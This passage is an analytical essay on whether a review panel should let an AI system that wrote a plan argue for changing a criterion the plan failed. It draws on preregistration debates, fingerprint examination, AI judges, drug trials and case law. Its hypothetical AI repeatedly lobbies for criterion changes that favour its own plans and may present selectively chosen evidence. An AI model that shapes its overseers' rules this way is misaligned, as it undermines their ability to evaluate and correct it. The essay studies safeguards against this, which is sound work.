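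3. Researchers who are willing to change tests when they meet a problem have more than one test available, even if they use only one in a particular study.
4. Nobody can list all the problems that might have come up in other samples, so nobody knows *k*.
5. The error rate, and with it the severity of the test, is therefore unknown. It would have been unknown without a preregistration too.

The argument applies even when nobody has cheated. In an example Rubin takes from Lakens, a researcher plans to compare two averages with Student's *t*-test, which assumes that both groups are equally spread out. If they turn out not to be, the researcher uses Welch's *t*-test, which doesn't need that assumption. If the study were repeated many times, the researcher would use Student's test in some repeats and Welch's in others.

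But the formula in the second step doesn't fit this example. It applies to someone who runs both tests and reports whichever one finds an effect, whereas this researcher looks at the spread and then runs a single test. If each test gives false positives in 5% of the studies where the researcher uses it, the overall rate is also 5%. The error rate rises if the researcher tends to switch tests when the first one gives an unwelcome result.

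The panel does have that tendency, because the AI system objects only to criteria that its plans fail. Rubin's argument is therefore stronger against the panel than against the researcher in his example. The 24% figure was calculated for a single alternative criterion, and the panel doesn't know how many others the system could have argued for.

In 2024, before Rubin's article appeared, Lakens suggested a way to deal with this. Other researchers can identify which analyses would have been defensible and check what result each gives. If the results all agree, the choice of analysis did no harm. Rubin replies that this covers only the alternatives that the present data suggest, and that other samples would have suggested different ones. He is right that Lakens's method can't give an exact error rate, but it can show that a conclusion depends on one doubtful choice, which is often what a reader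 most needs to know.

Mayo's answer depends on the reason for a change. Rubin describes an example from Mayo's work with the statistician David Cox, in which a researcher plans to analyse some measurements directly but switches to their logarithms after seeing the data. The error rate needs adjusting if the researcher switched because the logarithms gave a more significant result, but not if the reason was that they fit the assumptions of the method better. When both are true, Rubin says, an outsider would have to know what the researcher was thinking.

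The panel is in this position, since the new criterion may be better and also rescues the plan. A record can show whether the members had checkable evidence that the new criterion fits better, though it can't settle what they were thinking.

Mayo later returned to the subject in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale*, which does not mention Rubin. She argues that preregistration has a social purpose, to let other people audit a test, and a logical one, because a test's stated error rate is no longer correct if researchers have picked through the data. She also insists that an idea can pass a severe test even if someone thought of it after seeing the data. When she found a dent in her 1976 Camaro, she looked for a car whose tail fin matched it. She could use the dent both to find the car responsible and as evidence that it was responsible, because the wrong kind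 of car would almost certainly not have fitted.

The panel therefore needs to ask whether a search for objections would have found a convincing one even if the criterion were sound. It easily could have, because an advocate can try many objections and present only the one that works. A technical document showing that the second family lacks a necessary component would be much more like the tail fin, because such a document would rarely exist if the criterion were sound.

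Not everyone accepts that error rates matter once the data are in. According to the *likelihood principle*, the evidence depends only on how probable the observed data are under each hypothesis, so it makes no difference when someone thought of the hypothesis. Rubin reaches a similar conclusion by a different route, from Popper's philosophy of science. Popper measured the severity of a test as

*p*(*e*, *hb*) / *p*(*e*, *b*),

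which is the probability of the evidence *e* given the hypothesis *h* and background knowledge *b*, divided by its probability given the background knowledge alone. The researcher's motives and timing don't appear in the formula. Popper relied on other scientists to criticise biased work, and on this view the panel should publish the new criterion and let people attack it. That works well when the critics know as much as the advocate, but the people overseeing an AI system often don't.

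Rubin also warns that researchers who have registered a plan may become too attached to it and ignore good criticism, though he offers this only as a possibility. It is plausible, and a panel could become attached to its criteria in the same way.

His conclusion that preregistration doesn't help at all seems too strong. Even if the error rate is unknown with or without preregistration, it can be easier to estimate with it. Only someone who has the panel's original list can see that the panel changed one criterion out of five, in the plan's favour, after the plan had failed. The panel could also answer much of the objection by stating beforehand which changes it would consider. If it had named repeated runs as the only permitted substitute for a second family, it would know that *k* is two and could make both tests stricter to compensate.

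### A record for the panel

Suppose the panel adopts the AI system's proposal. Its deviation record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Old criterion, fixed on 2 March | The effect replicates on a second family of models |
| Stated purpose | To screen out accidental results |
| New criterion | The effect appears in at least three runs that retrain the first family from fresh starting points |
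| Date of the change | 20 March |
| What the panel knew by then | The plan fails the old criterion and would pass the new one |
| Who proposed the change | The AI system that wrote the plan |
| Who decided | Five panel members: two in favour before discussion, four after it |
| Reason | The second family may lack something that the training method needs |
| Evidence | The system's full argument, attached. Nobody has checked independently why the method failed |
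| Decisions left open | The system did not say how many runs are enough. The panel chose three, knowing that the pilot had four |
| Verdict | Old criterion: fail. New criterion: pass. Both together: fail |
| Earlier changes this year | Two, both proposed by the same system and both helpful to its plans |

Someone who reads this a year later will have several reasons to worry. The panel knew which plan the change would rescue. It chose the number of runs after seeing how many there were. Two members came to support the change during the discussion, and nobody had checked the main factual claim. The last row could also show a series of small corrections that all favour the same advocate, even if each looked reasonable at the time.

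The attached argument may help a reader catch a misleading selection of examples, but it won't always be enough. If the system described only the four earlier methods that supported its case, a reader could not tell from the record that the other 26 exist. The panel could add a field for evidence it requested but did not receive, though this would help only if the panel had thought to request the missing evidence.

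The reason the panel gives may not be what changed its mind. The AI judges that saw swapped author names seem to have written their reasons to fit choices they had already made, and panel members could do the same in good faith. They would remember the argument about the missing component but not how much more confident the system had sounded than they felt.

The record also would not show drift in how the panel applies criteria whose wording stays the same. If the panel gradually became more generous about what counts as an effect "large enough to matter in practice", it would have no change to write down unless it had recorded the threshold as a number. To detect such drift, the panel would have to rescore old plans from time to time and add the scores to the file.

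## Limits on changes, and reviewers who have not seen the argument

A record lets others check a revision afterwards, but it doesn't prevent a bad one. Forensic scientists have debated whether to require more than a record, because fingerprint examiners face a problem like the panel's. An examiner marks the *minutiae*, the points where a ridge ends or splits, on a smudged print from a crime scene, then looks at a clear print from a suspect. The clear print may reveal a real detail the examiner overlooked in the smudge, or it may lead the examiner to see one that isn't there.

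*Sequential unmasking* requires examiners to analyse the crime-scene evidence and write down their findings before they see the suspect's sample. Afterwards they may change as much of their analysis as they like, provided they document every change.

Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, replied that this isn't enough. Documenting a change doesn't stop it from being biased, and only makes the possible bias easier to see. Their letter, which some of the inventors of sequential unmasking also signed, suggests several limits:

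- The examiner may make only a certain number of changes, or change only a certain share of the analysis.
- The examiner may add to the first analysis but not delete anything from it.
- The examiner records how confident each judgment is before seeing the suspect's sample. Tentative judgments are easy to revise later. If the examiner wants to change a confident one, another examiner reviews the change blind, or the rules forbid it altogether.

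If an examiner records being unsure about most of a print, the laboratory can also identify the risk of bias before anyone sees the suspect's sample. Dror and colleagues suggest that several examiners then analyse the print separately and agree on what it contains before they continue.

### What fingerprint examiners change

Examiners use their freedom to make changes in almost every identification. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners’ markup between Analysis and Comparison*, gave 170 examiners 22 pairs of prints each. In 17 pairs both prints came from the same finger, and in five they didn't, but the examiners didn't know these proportions. The software showed the crime-scene print first and saved every later change to the marks on it. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the examiner added or deleted at least one of the minutiae:

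| Examiner's conclusion | Prints from the same finger | Prints from different fingers |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 90.3% | The only case |
| Inconclusive | 55.8% | 23.3% |
| Exclusion | 40.8% | 28.1% |

Examiners made 1,696 identifications, and all but one were correct. About nine in ten of the correct identifications involved changes, so a ban on changes would have disrupted them. The rows for inconclusive results and exclusions also suggest that many of the changes were corrections. Examiners who reached the same conclusion made more changes when the prints really matched, presumably because the second print drew their attention to features that were there.

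Ulery and colleagues conclude that extensive changes are a poor sign of error, which weakens the case for a cap. Examiners sometimes make such changes on the way to a correct identification, and another study found false identifications without them. In the false identification, the examiner first marked 17 minutiae, then deleted 16, moved the other and added 13 new ones. None of the ten other examiners who saw the same pair made the error. But the same examiner also kept none of the original minutiae in 15 other comparisons, and none of those ended in a false identification. Ulery and colleagues think it would be more useful to look for examiners who change an unusual amount across many cases. This one deleted 7.5 minutiae per comparison, against a median of 0.7.

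A rule that allowed additions but not deletions would have left 16 unmatched points on the record, which might have made the examiner hesitate. But it would also have allowed all 13 additions, and the false match depended almost entirely on them.

The confidence rule depends on people knowing when they are right. Examiners were supposed to colour an area of a print as clear only if they were certain of every minutia in it, but they changed minutiae in clear areas in 72% of their identifications. The examiner who made the false identification rated the comparison "easy". Several examiners' combined clarity ratings predicted later changes slightly better than each examiner's own rating did, so a laboratory would do better to ask several people how confident they are.

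### Revising a threshold

Examiners also made a judgment that is closer to a criterion than the marks, which are readings of the evidence. Before they saw the second print, they decided whether the first was good enough to identify someone or only good enough to rule people out. They judged it only good enough to rule people out in 404 comparisons where the prints came from the same finger and in 187 where they didn't. After seeing the second print, they made an identification in 103 of the 404 and in none of the 187.

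Holding examiners to their first judgment would have lost 103 correct identifications and prevented no false ones. This is probably the study's best evidence for allowing revisions. It isn't conclusive, because a true error rate as high as about 1.6% could still produce no errors in 187 attempts, and that rate would be far too high for evidence that can send someone to prison.

Documentation may have caused some of these revisions. Of the matching prints that examiners first judged good enough only for ruling people out, they went on to identify 26% in this test, but only 1.8% in an earlier test that didn't require them to mark features. The gap was similar on 83 pairs that appeared in both tests, at 24% and 3%. Ulery and colleagues suspect that examiners became more willing to make an identification as they marked more matching features. The revisions happened to be right in this test, but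 writing out the reasons for a change may affect whether a panel makes it.

Some judgments that change after a reviewer sees an argument would have changed without it. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 examiners on fingerprint pairs they had compared about seven months earlier. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions, and most of the changed decisions became inconclusive.

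None of this tests whether sequential unmasking, or any limit added to it, makes examiners more accurate. The 2014 study had everyone work in the same order, so it had no comparison group. Its error rates were similar to those in the earlier test without marking, which gives no sign that documenting changes reduced errors. Dror and colleagues give reasons for their limits but report no experiment testing them.

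### The same limits on the panel's criteria

A cap on changes would not have helped the panel much. The AI system's plan failed only one criterion, so the system needed only one change.

Allowing additions but not deletions would have worked better for the panel than for fingerprint examiners. More matching minutiae strengthen the case for an identification, but more criteria can only make it harder for a plan to pass, because a plan has to meet all of them. The AI system could have persuaded the panel to add a requirement for repeated runs, but not to drop the requirement for a second family of models, so its plan would still have failed. However, the panel could never remove a bad criterion. Its list would become stricter every year, and an advocate could still argue for a new criterion that would exclude a rival's plan.

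Under the confidence rule, the panel would have written down on 2 March how sure it was of each criterion. If most members had called the fourth criterion a rough guess, they could have revised it fairly easily. If they had been certain of it, the AI system's argument would have gone to someone outside the panel. This rule seems the most sensible of the limits, but a panel could abuse it by calling every criterion tentative. Requiring the panel to name in advance what evidence would change its mind about each criterion could prevent this.

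### A rulebook that the judge may adjust

Another way to limit judges is to give them a starting point and restrict how far they can move from it. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) tested this on AI judges with a method from wargaming, where referees have long disagreed about how closely to follow a rulebook. The test used 378 actions from nine games of a scripted exercise. For each action, a player stated the odds of success and gave arguments for and against. A referee used these to set a target number, and the roll of a 20-sided die decided whether the action succeeded.

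Epstein kept the rolls fixed and changed how the referee set the target. In one version, a formula set it. In another, an AI judge started from the formula's target and could adjust that number if it gave a reason. In a third, the judge chose the target without a rulebook. For example, a player claimed a 60% chance of success and the die showed 10. The rulebook set a target of 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, judging without the rulebook, set a target of 12 and added nothing, so the same action failed.

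Two of the judges then ruled on everything again. The table shows how many outcomes changed:

| AI judge | Adjusting the rulebook | No rulebook |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

The rulebook made both judges more consistent, and not only because they copied its numbers. Opus 5 was the more consistent of the two, even though it kept the rulebook's target in only 16.4% of its rulings, compared with 92.9% for Gemini.

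More consistent rulings aren't necessarily more accurate. Epstein says the study can't show which rulings were right, because the exercise has no correct answers. There is also reason to doubt their accuracy, because the rulebook calculated its target from the player's stated odds, so a player who exaggerated would have received an easier target every time. When Gemini could only adjust the rulebook, the correlation between the player's odds and the target was −0.93, compared with −0.31 when it had no rulebook. So the judge became more consistent partly by relying more on the player's claims.

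Nobody argued with the judges after they had ruled, so the study measures noise, not resistance to persuasion. Less noise would still make it easier for a panel to notice persuasion.

A group of four AI judges, each voting separately, reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but the number of successful actions rose by only 8, because 24 failures became successes and 16 successes became failures. A company that watched only how many plans its panel approved could miss a large change in which plans it approved. The judges could also say they weren't sure, but none did in 1,511 rulings, and their reported confidence never fell below 0.56 out of 1. A rule that lets judges revise only their tentative judgments would be no use with judges that never report any.

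These results come from one exercise, and nine games is a small sample. Epstein also runs a consultancy that could profit from wider use of wargaming methods.

### A drug trial that changed its main outcome

The limits so far restrict what a judge may change, whereas clinical trials more often restrict what the people making the change know. A trial's *primary outcome* is the measure its researchers name in advance as the main test of whether a treatment works, so changing it after the trial has begun is a serious revision.

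ACTT-1 tested the antiviral drug remdesivir on adults in hospital with Covid-19. It began enrolling patients on 21 February 2020 and randomly assigned 1,062 to the drug or a placebo. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who had received the drug. The researchers first planned to compare how ill the patients were on day 15, using a seven-point scale. According to *Efficacy and harms of remdesivir for the treatment of COVID-19*, they replaced it with an eight-point scale on 20 March. Two days later, the trial's statisticians proposed a different outcome: how long patients took to recover, measured over about four weeks.

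The statisticians did not know which patients had received the drug and had seen no outcome data. By then 72 patients had enrolled, about 7% of the final number. The reason for the change came from outside the trial, where doctors were learning that Covid-19 could last longer than they had thought, so a single check on day 15 might miss a later difference. The researchers adopted the new outcome on 2 April, before any interim results were available, and kept the old one as a secondary outcome.

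Patients who received remdesivir recovered in a median of 10 days, compared with 15 days for those on the placebo. The original outcome also favoured the drug, as the odds of a better score on day 15 were about 1.5 times as high with remdesivir (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 1.9). So the change did not turn a failed trial into a successful one, and the worry that prompted it turned out to be partly unnecessary.

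The change would have been legitimate even if the drug had shown no benefit on the old outcome. The statisticians had no way of knowing that the new outcome would favour the drug, so they could not have chosen it for that reason. Employees of Gilead, which makes remdesivir, were on the trial's weekly calls and took part in discussions of its design. But the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases made the decisions, and because the trial was blinded, Gilead had no results to argue from.

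By contrast, the panel knew which plan the change would rescue and heard the reason for the change from the system that would benefit.

### When "before any results" means less

Another remdesivir trial, sponsored by Gilead, changed its primary outcome in the same month. It compared a five-day course with a ten-day course. On 15 March 2020, after enrolment had begun, the researchers replaced the share of patients whose temperature was back to normal on day 14 with a broader measure of how ill the patients were. They also lowered the minimum age from 18 to 12 and stopped requiring patients to have a fever. As in ACTT-1, the researchers made these changes before any results were available.

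But the Gilead trial was *open-label*, so doctors and patients knew who was receiving which course. A doctor could have noticed that patients on one course were recovering well but still had fevers, and mentioned it to a colleague long before anyone analysed the data. There is no evidence that this happened, and dropping temperature is easy to defend once patients no longer need a fever to join. Wiki Journal Club's *ACTT-1* reports that the two courses had similar outcomes, so the change didn't produce a striking result in favour of either. Still, knowing that a change was made "before any results" is less reassuring when the people involved can see how patients on each course are doing.

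Even a blameless change can cause statistical problems if somebody has already looked at the data. Suppose researchers check a trial's first outcome several times, planning to stop early if the drug looks good. They stop, then adopt a second outcome for reasons unrelated to their results. If the two outcomes are related, the same chance results that led them to stop could also make the drug look good on the second outcome. Yarahmadi, Dodd and colleagues (2025) show in *Group‐Sequential Designs With an Externally‐Driven Change of Primary Endpoint* that an ordinary test would then produce too many false positives.

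They correct for this by assuming the effect on the first outcome that would make a false positive on the second most likely, and setting the threshold high enough to allow for it. In their simulated example, based on ACTT-1, the trial stops at the third of five planned checks. The drug's test score on the new outcome is 2.24, which passes both the ordinary threshold of 1.96 and the corrected one of 2.09. If the researchers had been more cautious and treated the new outcome as though they had used it to decide when to stop, the threshold would have been about 2.4 and the drug would have failed.

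ACTT-1 didn't need the correction, because its safety board hadn't yet reviewed the results when the change was made. A panel that has already seen the pilot results can't undo that, so it needs help from someone who hasn't seen them.

### What an unexposed reviewer has to know

An *unexposed reviewer* assesses a proposed revision without having seen the advocate's argument or knowing whom the revision favours. The ACTT-1 statisticians met only the second condition. They proposed a longer follow-up themselves and knew why someone might want it, but they didn't know which group of patients it would help.

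Their reason for the change was simple and came from published reports, so it didn't matter much that they knew it. The panel's case is harder because a reviewer who hears nothing about the AI system's argument can't judge whether it is right, and one who reads the whole argument may be persuaded in the same way as the panel. A company can only partly solve this problem, by controlling how much the reviewer learns and in what form.

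### Restating the argument neutrally

Somebody could rewrite the AI system's argument in plain language, without its confident tone and without saying who made it. The experiments on AI debate and on literary passages give some reason to do this, since presentation and authors' names both moved judges' verdicts. For the panel, the restatement might read:

> We want to screen out accidental results. Should we require that an effect (A) replicates on a second family of models, or (B) appears in at least three runs that retrain the first family? A method may fail A because the second family lacks something the method needs, while B can't rule out that the effect depends on a quirk of the first family.

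The last sentence is not in the system's argument. Whoever writes the restatement has to add the case for the old criterion, because the advocate had no reason to make it.

The obvious weakness is that the panel member who writes the summary has heard the argument and, if convinced by it, will probably make the summary convincing too. The panel could ask one member who voted for the change and one who voted against it to agree on the wording, though they may compromise on a summary too vague to assess.

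Some good arguments can't be judged from a summary. If a physicist finds a mistake in an answer key, the argument is the calculation itself, and a reviewer who is told only that "the answer is wrong because of an error in the third step" has nothing to check. An argument built from many small pieces of evidence has a similar problem, because each piece looks trivial alone and a summary has no room for all of them. A reviewer who sees only the summary will tend to reject such arguments, however good they are.

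Summarising a bad argument may improve it, because a careful writer fills in missing steps and removes contradictions, often without noticing. If the AI system has described only the four earlier failures, out of 30, that support its case, an accurate summary of its argument will be just as misleading.

The best compromise is to shorten the advocate's prose but keep all of its evidence. The reviewer would get the neutral question along with any calculations, code or technical documents, and could ask for more. Reviews would take longer, and an AI system could easily supply more evidence than a person has time to read.

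### Hiding whom the change favours

The reviewer could instead read the full argument without seeing the plan or its results. The panel would have to cut the AI system's remark that the effect appeared in all the repeated runs, but this would lose little, since those runs show that the plan would pass the new criterion, not that the new criterion is better.

This works well in a drug trial, where a new outcome could help either group. It works less well for the panel, because people rarely propose dropping a criterion they have met. A reviewer who sees a proposal to drop the second family will guess that some plan has just failed on it.

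The company could make guessing harder by sending some reviewers the reverse proposal. Half would hear that the present rule requires a second family and that someone wants to replace it with repeated runs. The other half would hear that the present rule requires repeated runs and that someone wants to replace it with a second family. Each proposal would come with an equally good argument. Suppose that ten reviewers get each version, and the votes are:

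| Proposal | For the change | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the second family with repeated runs | 7 | 3 |
| Replace repeated runs with the second family | 6 | 4 |

If the company had sent only the first proposal, it would have seen a 7–3 majority for repeated runs. Across both proposals, the 20 reviewers split almost evenly, with 11 choosing repeated runs and nine choosing the second family. Most of them agreed with the proposal they received. If reviewers had really preferred repeated runs by 7 to 3, only about three of the second group would have voted to give them up, but six did.

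The method involves misleading some reviewers about the current rule, so the company should tell reviewers beforehand that it sometimes does this. Like the reversal test, the method can detect favouritism but not error.

### Asking reviewers to find faults unprompted

The reviewers given the least information see only the criteria and their purposes, and are asked to identify problems with the criteria. If they raise the AI system's objection on their own, the system's eloquence can't have persuaded them.

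The catch is that people who look for faults usually find some. Suppose that five reviewers work separately. If the fourth criterion really has the fault that the system describes, each reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing it. If it doesn't, each still has a 10% chance of raising the same objection by mistake. The chance that at least one of them raises it is then

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83% if the fault is real, and 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41% if it isn't.

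If a panel starts with a 10% chance that the criterion is faulty, one such objection raises that chance only to about 18%. The chance that at least two reviewers raise the objection is 47% if the criterion is faulty and 8% if it is sound, so two objections would raise the panel's estimate of a fault to 39%. If fewer than two reviewers object, the estimate falls only to about 6%, so this outcome is only weak evidence that the criterion is sound.

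The main drawback of asking reviewers to find faults unprompted is that they may need someone to tell them where to look, as with the errors in *TheoPhysEval*. The advocate may be the only one who knows enough to do so.

The company can make the test more informative by having reviewers examine all five criteria. If they criticise the others as often as the fourth, their complaints about the fourth are only weak evidence against it.

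### Separate votes before discussion

Recording separate votes before the panel talks takes almost no effort and stops the members from influencing one another's votes, but the advocate they have all heard can still influence every vote. The panel also can't learn from a member who knows something the others don't, unless it allows a discussion and a second vote afterwards.

A panel shouldn't treat a unanimous vote as safe, because disagreement among judges doesn't always show where the panel is likely to go wrong. In *Jagged Judges*, the verdicts that first divided the AI judges were the ones that later changed most under pressure. But in the wargaming study, Epstein found that how much the four judges disagreed barely predicted where their joint ruling would differ from the rulebook's, with a correlation of 0.02. The studies measured different kinds of change, so they may both be right.

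### Showing reviewers the argument in stages

These methods fit together if the company applies sequential unmasking to the reviewers themselves. They begin by knowing almost nothing, give a written judgment, learn a little more, and judge again. Suppose that the company finds five engineers who know both families of models and have no connection with the plan:

| Stage | What each engineer sees | Separate votes for replacing the second family |
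|---|---|---|
| 1 | All five criteria and their purposes, with a request to find faults | No vote, but one engineer questions the fourth criterion |
| 2 | A request to look harder at the fourth criterion | 1 of 5 |
| 3 | The neutral restatement | 2 of 5 |
| 4 | The system's full argument and evidence, without the plan or its results | 4 of 5 |

If the company had asked the engineers only at the end, it would have seen four of five votes in favor and probably approved the change. Asking in stages showed that two engineers changed their minds only when they read the argument in the system's own words. Either the restatement had left out something important, or the system's wording had persuaded them.

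The company can investigate this by asking both engineers what changed their minds. Suppose they point to a technical document showing that the second family lacks a component the training method needs. The company adds the document to the restatement and gives both to five new engineers, who never see the system's argument. If most of them also vote for the change, the document probably persuaded the original two. If only two do, the system's presentation probably had more influence, and the panel should keep the fourth criterion for now. With five people in each group, the result could still be due to chance, and the system may have picked the document from many.

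Ten such engineers will be hard to find. The people who know a family of models best often work for the company that built it, and they may have a stake in how it looks. AI reviewers are cheaper, and a model in a new session has no memory of arguments from earlier sessions. But the company shouldn't use the model that wrote the plan, because AI judges tend to favour their own writing, as Epstein notes from earlier research.

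A company would not have the resources to do all this for every objection to every criterion. Recording the panel's confidence in each criterion beforehand would help the company decide how much to do. If the panel had called its fourth criterion a rough guess, a neutral restatement and a couple of outside reviewers might be enough. If it had been certain and then reversed itself within three weeks, after hearing from the only party that stood to gain, the full procedure would be worth the trouble.

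## Applying new criteria only to later cases

Outside reviewers are scarce, and even a very good review leaves the AI system with a strong incentive to argue. *Prospective application* is meant to reduce that incentive. The panel may change its criteria after hearing an argument, but it applies the new criteria only to cases that arise after the change and still judges the plan that prompted the argument by the old ones.

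The argument for this rule goes roughly like this:

1. An advocate attacks a criterion in order to change the verdict on its own case.
2. Under prospective application, a revision can't change that verdict.
3. So the advocate gains nothing in the present case by securing a revision.
4. Judges who know that the present verdict won't change have less at stake when they weigh the argument.
5. So the revisions they make are more likely to be corrections and less likely to be drift.

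The rule protects the present verdict by definition. The doubtful parts are the claims about what advocates want and about how judges think.

Lower stakes should help a panel that is tempted to rescue a plan it likes. But judges with no stake still have expectations, and an advocate can talk them into a bad criterion. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people who heard a consultant gave up right answers about as often as wrong ones, though they had nothing to gain either way. Applying a new criterion only to later cases limits what the advocate gains, but it doesn't make the argument easier to assess.

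If the AI system is right, the rule also makes the panel reject a good plan under a criterion the panel no longer believes in. Courts have long argued about whether this drawback is acceptable.

### Courts that changed a rule for the future

When a court concludes that an earlier court got the law wrong, it normally applies the corrected law to the dispute it is deciding, even though the people involved acted before the correction. *Prospective overruling* is an exception. In the pure form, the new rule applies only to events after the judgment. In selective forms, it also applies to the parties to the case that changed the rule, and sometimes to everyone else already in court.

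The U.S. Supreme Court case *Great Northern Railway Co. v. Sunburst Oil & Refining Co.* (1932) began as a dispute over freight charges. A Montana state board set the rates railways could charge. In 1921, Montana's highest court had ruled that a shipper who paid an approved rate could recover the excess if the board later found the rate unreasonable. Sunburst paid a rate that assumed its petroleum distillate weighed 7.4 pounds per gallon. It weighed at most 6.6, so the railway was charging for at least 12% more weight than it carried. The board lowered the rate, and Sunburst sued for the difference.

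On appeal, Montana's court decided that its 1921 ruling had been a mistake. It said it would not follow the ruling in future, but it applied the ruling to Sunburst's claim because both companies had done business while it was the law. So the railway had to pay under a rule the court had just rejected, much as the AI system's plan would fail under a criterion the panel had just abandoned. The railway complained that this violated the US Constitution. Justice Benjamin Cardozo replied that the Constitution "has no voice upon the subject", which left each state to choose for itself. He didn't say whether the practice was a good one.

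In *Linkletter v. Walker* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to apply a new rule to a prisoner who had run out of appeals before the Court adopted it. The rule came from *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961), which barred state courts from using evidence that the police had seized illegally. Linkletter was serving nine years for burglary in Louisiana, where police had searched his home and business without a warrant. The Court weighed the purpose of the new rule, how far people had relied on the old one, and how reopening old cases would affect the courts. The new rule was meant to deter illegal searches, and freeing Linkletter couldn't deter searches that had already happened. States had relied on the old rule in thousands of cases, and new hearings would often have depended on lost evidence and fading memories.

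The Court stressed that nobody questioned the reliability of the evidence against him. It had applied other new rules to old convictions when the fault could have made the trial unreliable, as when the defendant had no lawyer. That distinction counts against the panel applying its new criteria only to later cases, since a bad test for accidental results leads directly to wrong verdicts.

*Linkletter* also had the odd result that the Court left Linkletter's conviction in place after overturning Mapp's, even though the search in her case came first.

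### Why the US Supreme Court turned against it

After *Linkletter*, the U.S. Supreme Court denied the benefit of some new rules even to defendants who were still appealing. It ended this practice in *Griffith v. Kentucky* (1987). A year earlier, in *Batson v. Kentucky*, the Court had made it easier for defendants to show that a prosecutor had removed jurors because of their race. The same Kentucky court had tried Batson and Randall Griffith about three months apart, with the same prosecutor, who struck four of the five prospective Black jurors in Griffith's trial. Griffith's appeal was still open when the Court decided *Batson*, which it had happened to take first.

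In Griffith v. Kentucky (1987), the US Supreme Court held that a new rule for criminal trials applies to every case in which an appeal is still open, even if the rule is a clear break with the past. The Court reasoned that courts exist to decide cases, so a court that announces a rule in one case but decides similar cases under the old rule is acting like a legislature. It also reasoned that defendants in the same situation should get the same treatment.

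*Harper v. Virginia Department of Taxation* (1993) extended this to civil cases. The Court had ruled in 1989 that a state could not tax federal pensions while exempting those of its own retired employees. Virginia was one of 23 states that favoured their own retirees in some way at the time, and 421 federal retirees asked it for refunds. Virginia's courts refused because they held that the ruling applied only to the future. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, holding that once it has applied a rule of federal law to the parties before it, every court must apply that rule in all cases that are still open, whenever the events took place. The Court did not order refunds, because Virginia might be able to remedy the unequal treatment in another way. It also left intact whatever freedom states have to apply new rulings on their own law only to later cases, as Montana had done.

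Justice Antonin Scalia called prospective decisions "the handmaid of judicial activism". He argued that judges overturn precedents more readily when doing so can't upset anything in the past. Justice Hugo Black had similarly argued in 1961 that having to apply new rules to the past restrained judges from making law.

Not all of these objections apply to the panel. It wrote the criteria, so it can reasonably act like a legislature. The complaint about unequal treatment counts mainly against selective changes. If the panel changed its fourth criterion for this plan alone, the AI system would benefit from the change, as Mapp did, while anyone whose plan had failed the same criterion a month earlier would be denied that benefit, as Linkletter was. A purely prospective change at least treats all the earlier plans alike.

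Scalia's objection does apply here. A panel applying the new criterion to the plan under review would see an immediate consequence of a mistake. If the criterion affects only future plans, a mistake feels less serious, and the panel may well accept a weaker argument. So prospective application could reduce the pressure on the judges and still lead to more bad revisions. None of these cases provides a measure of how often that happens.

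### A bank that asked for a future-only ruling

British judges have been even more reluctant to apply new rulings only to later cases. In *National Westminster Bank Plc v Spectrum Plus Ltd and Others* (2005), a company had become insolvent, and its bank claimed first call on the money the company's customers owed. A High Court decision from 1979 supported the bank, and lenders had relied on it ever since. The House of Lords concluded that the 1979 decision was wrong, which put certain other creditors ahead of the bank.

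The bank had asked the Lords, if they reached that conclusion, to correct the law only for later transactions. They declined because, according to A&L Goodbody's *Banking Case Law* (2005), a law firm's note, they thought a prospective ruling would come at the expense of those other creditors. *Why Spectrum Plus is bad news* gives an estimate of more than 550 affected insolvencies. Lord Nicholls did not rule out prospective rulings for ever, writing "Never say never" in a passage that *Former HL decision in Siebe Gorman overruled* reproduces. The Lords reserved them for wholly exceptional cases, and no English court had found such a case when *Retroactivity and Restraint* appeared.

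The bank's best argument was that it had relied on the old rule. Beswick (2021), in *Prospective Overruling Unravelled*, answers that a rule is usually in doubt before a court overturns it. Here, a 2001 decision on an appeal from New Zealand had already gone the other way. The other side may also have relied on its own understanding of the law, and it is strange to protect the party whose understanding turned out to be wrong. Likewise, if a panel had called its fourth criterion a rough guess from the start, authors would have less reason to complain when it changed.

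Beswick's other main objection is that prospective overruling will lead fewer people to challenge bad rules. Someone who pays for a long lawsuit and convinces the court that a rule is bad gains very little if they still lose under that rule. Supporters of the practice have suggested that a public fund could pay such a person's legal costs. A company could similarly reward people who find faults in its criteria, while leaving the verdicts on their plans unchanged. Supporters also point out that organisations often in court will still want a better rule for next time. Beswick thinks the supporters' answers only partly meet the objection.

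### Cancelling and starting again

When public buyers in the European Union find a serious fault in their criteria for awarding a contract, they may not use either the old criteria or new ones. Buyers publish the criteria, and companies prepare their bids to suit them. Once buyers have opened the bids, they may not change the criteria, because they could then choose a favourite and write criteria to match.

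The Court of Justice of the European Union does let authorities fill in some details later. In *ATI EAC* (2005), a transport company in Venice had set aside 25 points for how bidders would organise a bus service. After the bids arrived, its committee divided those points among five headings. The court ruled that an authority may do this if it meets three conditions:

- The division does not alter the published criteria.
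- It contains nothing that could have changed how the bidders prepared their bids, if they had known about it.
- The authority did not base it on anything likely to discriminate against one of the bidders.

*TNS Dimarso* (2016) concerned a contract for a housing survey in Flanders, with quality and price worth 50 points each. The authority graded quality as high, satisfactory or low, a scale it had not disclosed to bidders. The court ruled that authorities don't have to publish their grading method in advance. They should normally settle it before opening the bids, but may settle it afterwards if they can show why they couldn't do so earlier. In either case, the method must not change the criteria or their relative weight. A coarse scale can change the weight in practice even if the wording stays the same. If every serious bid earns "high" for quality, price decides the contract, even though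 quality still carries half the points.

An authority can't delete a faulty criterion and judge the bids on the rest, because the bidders competed on it. In *EVN and Wienstrom* (2003), an Austrian authority buying electricity gave 45% of the weight to a criterion that rewarded bidders for having more renewable electricity than the authority would use. The court held that if a review body annuls such a criterion, the authority must cancel the competition. It can then start a new one.

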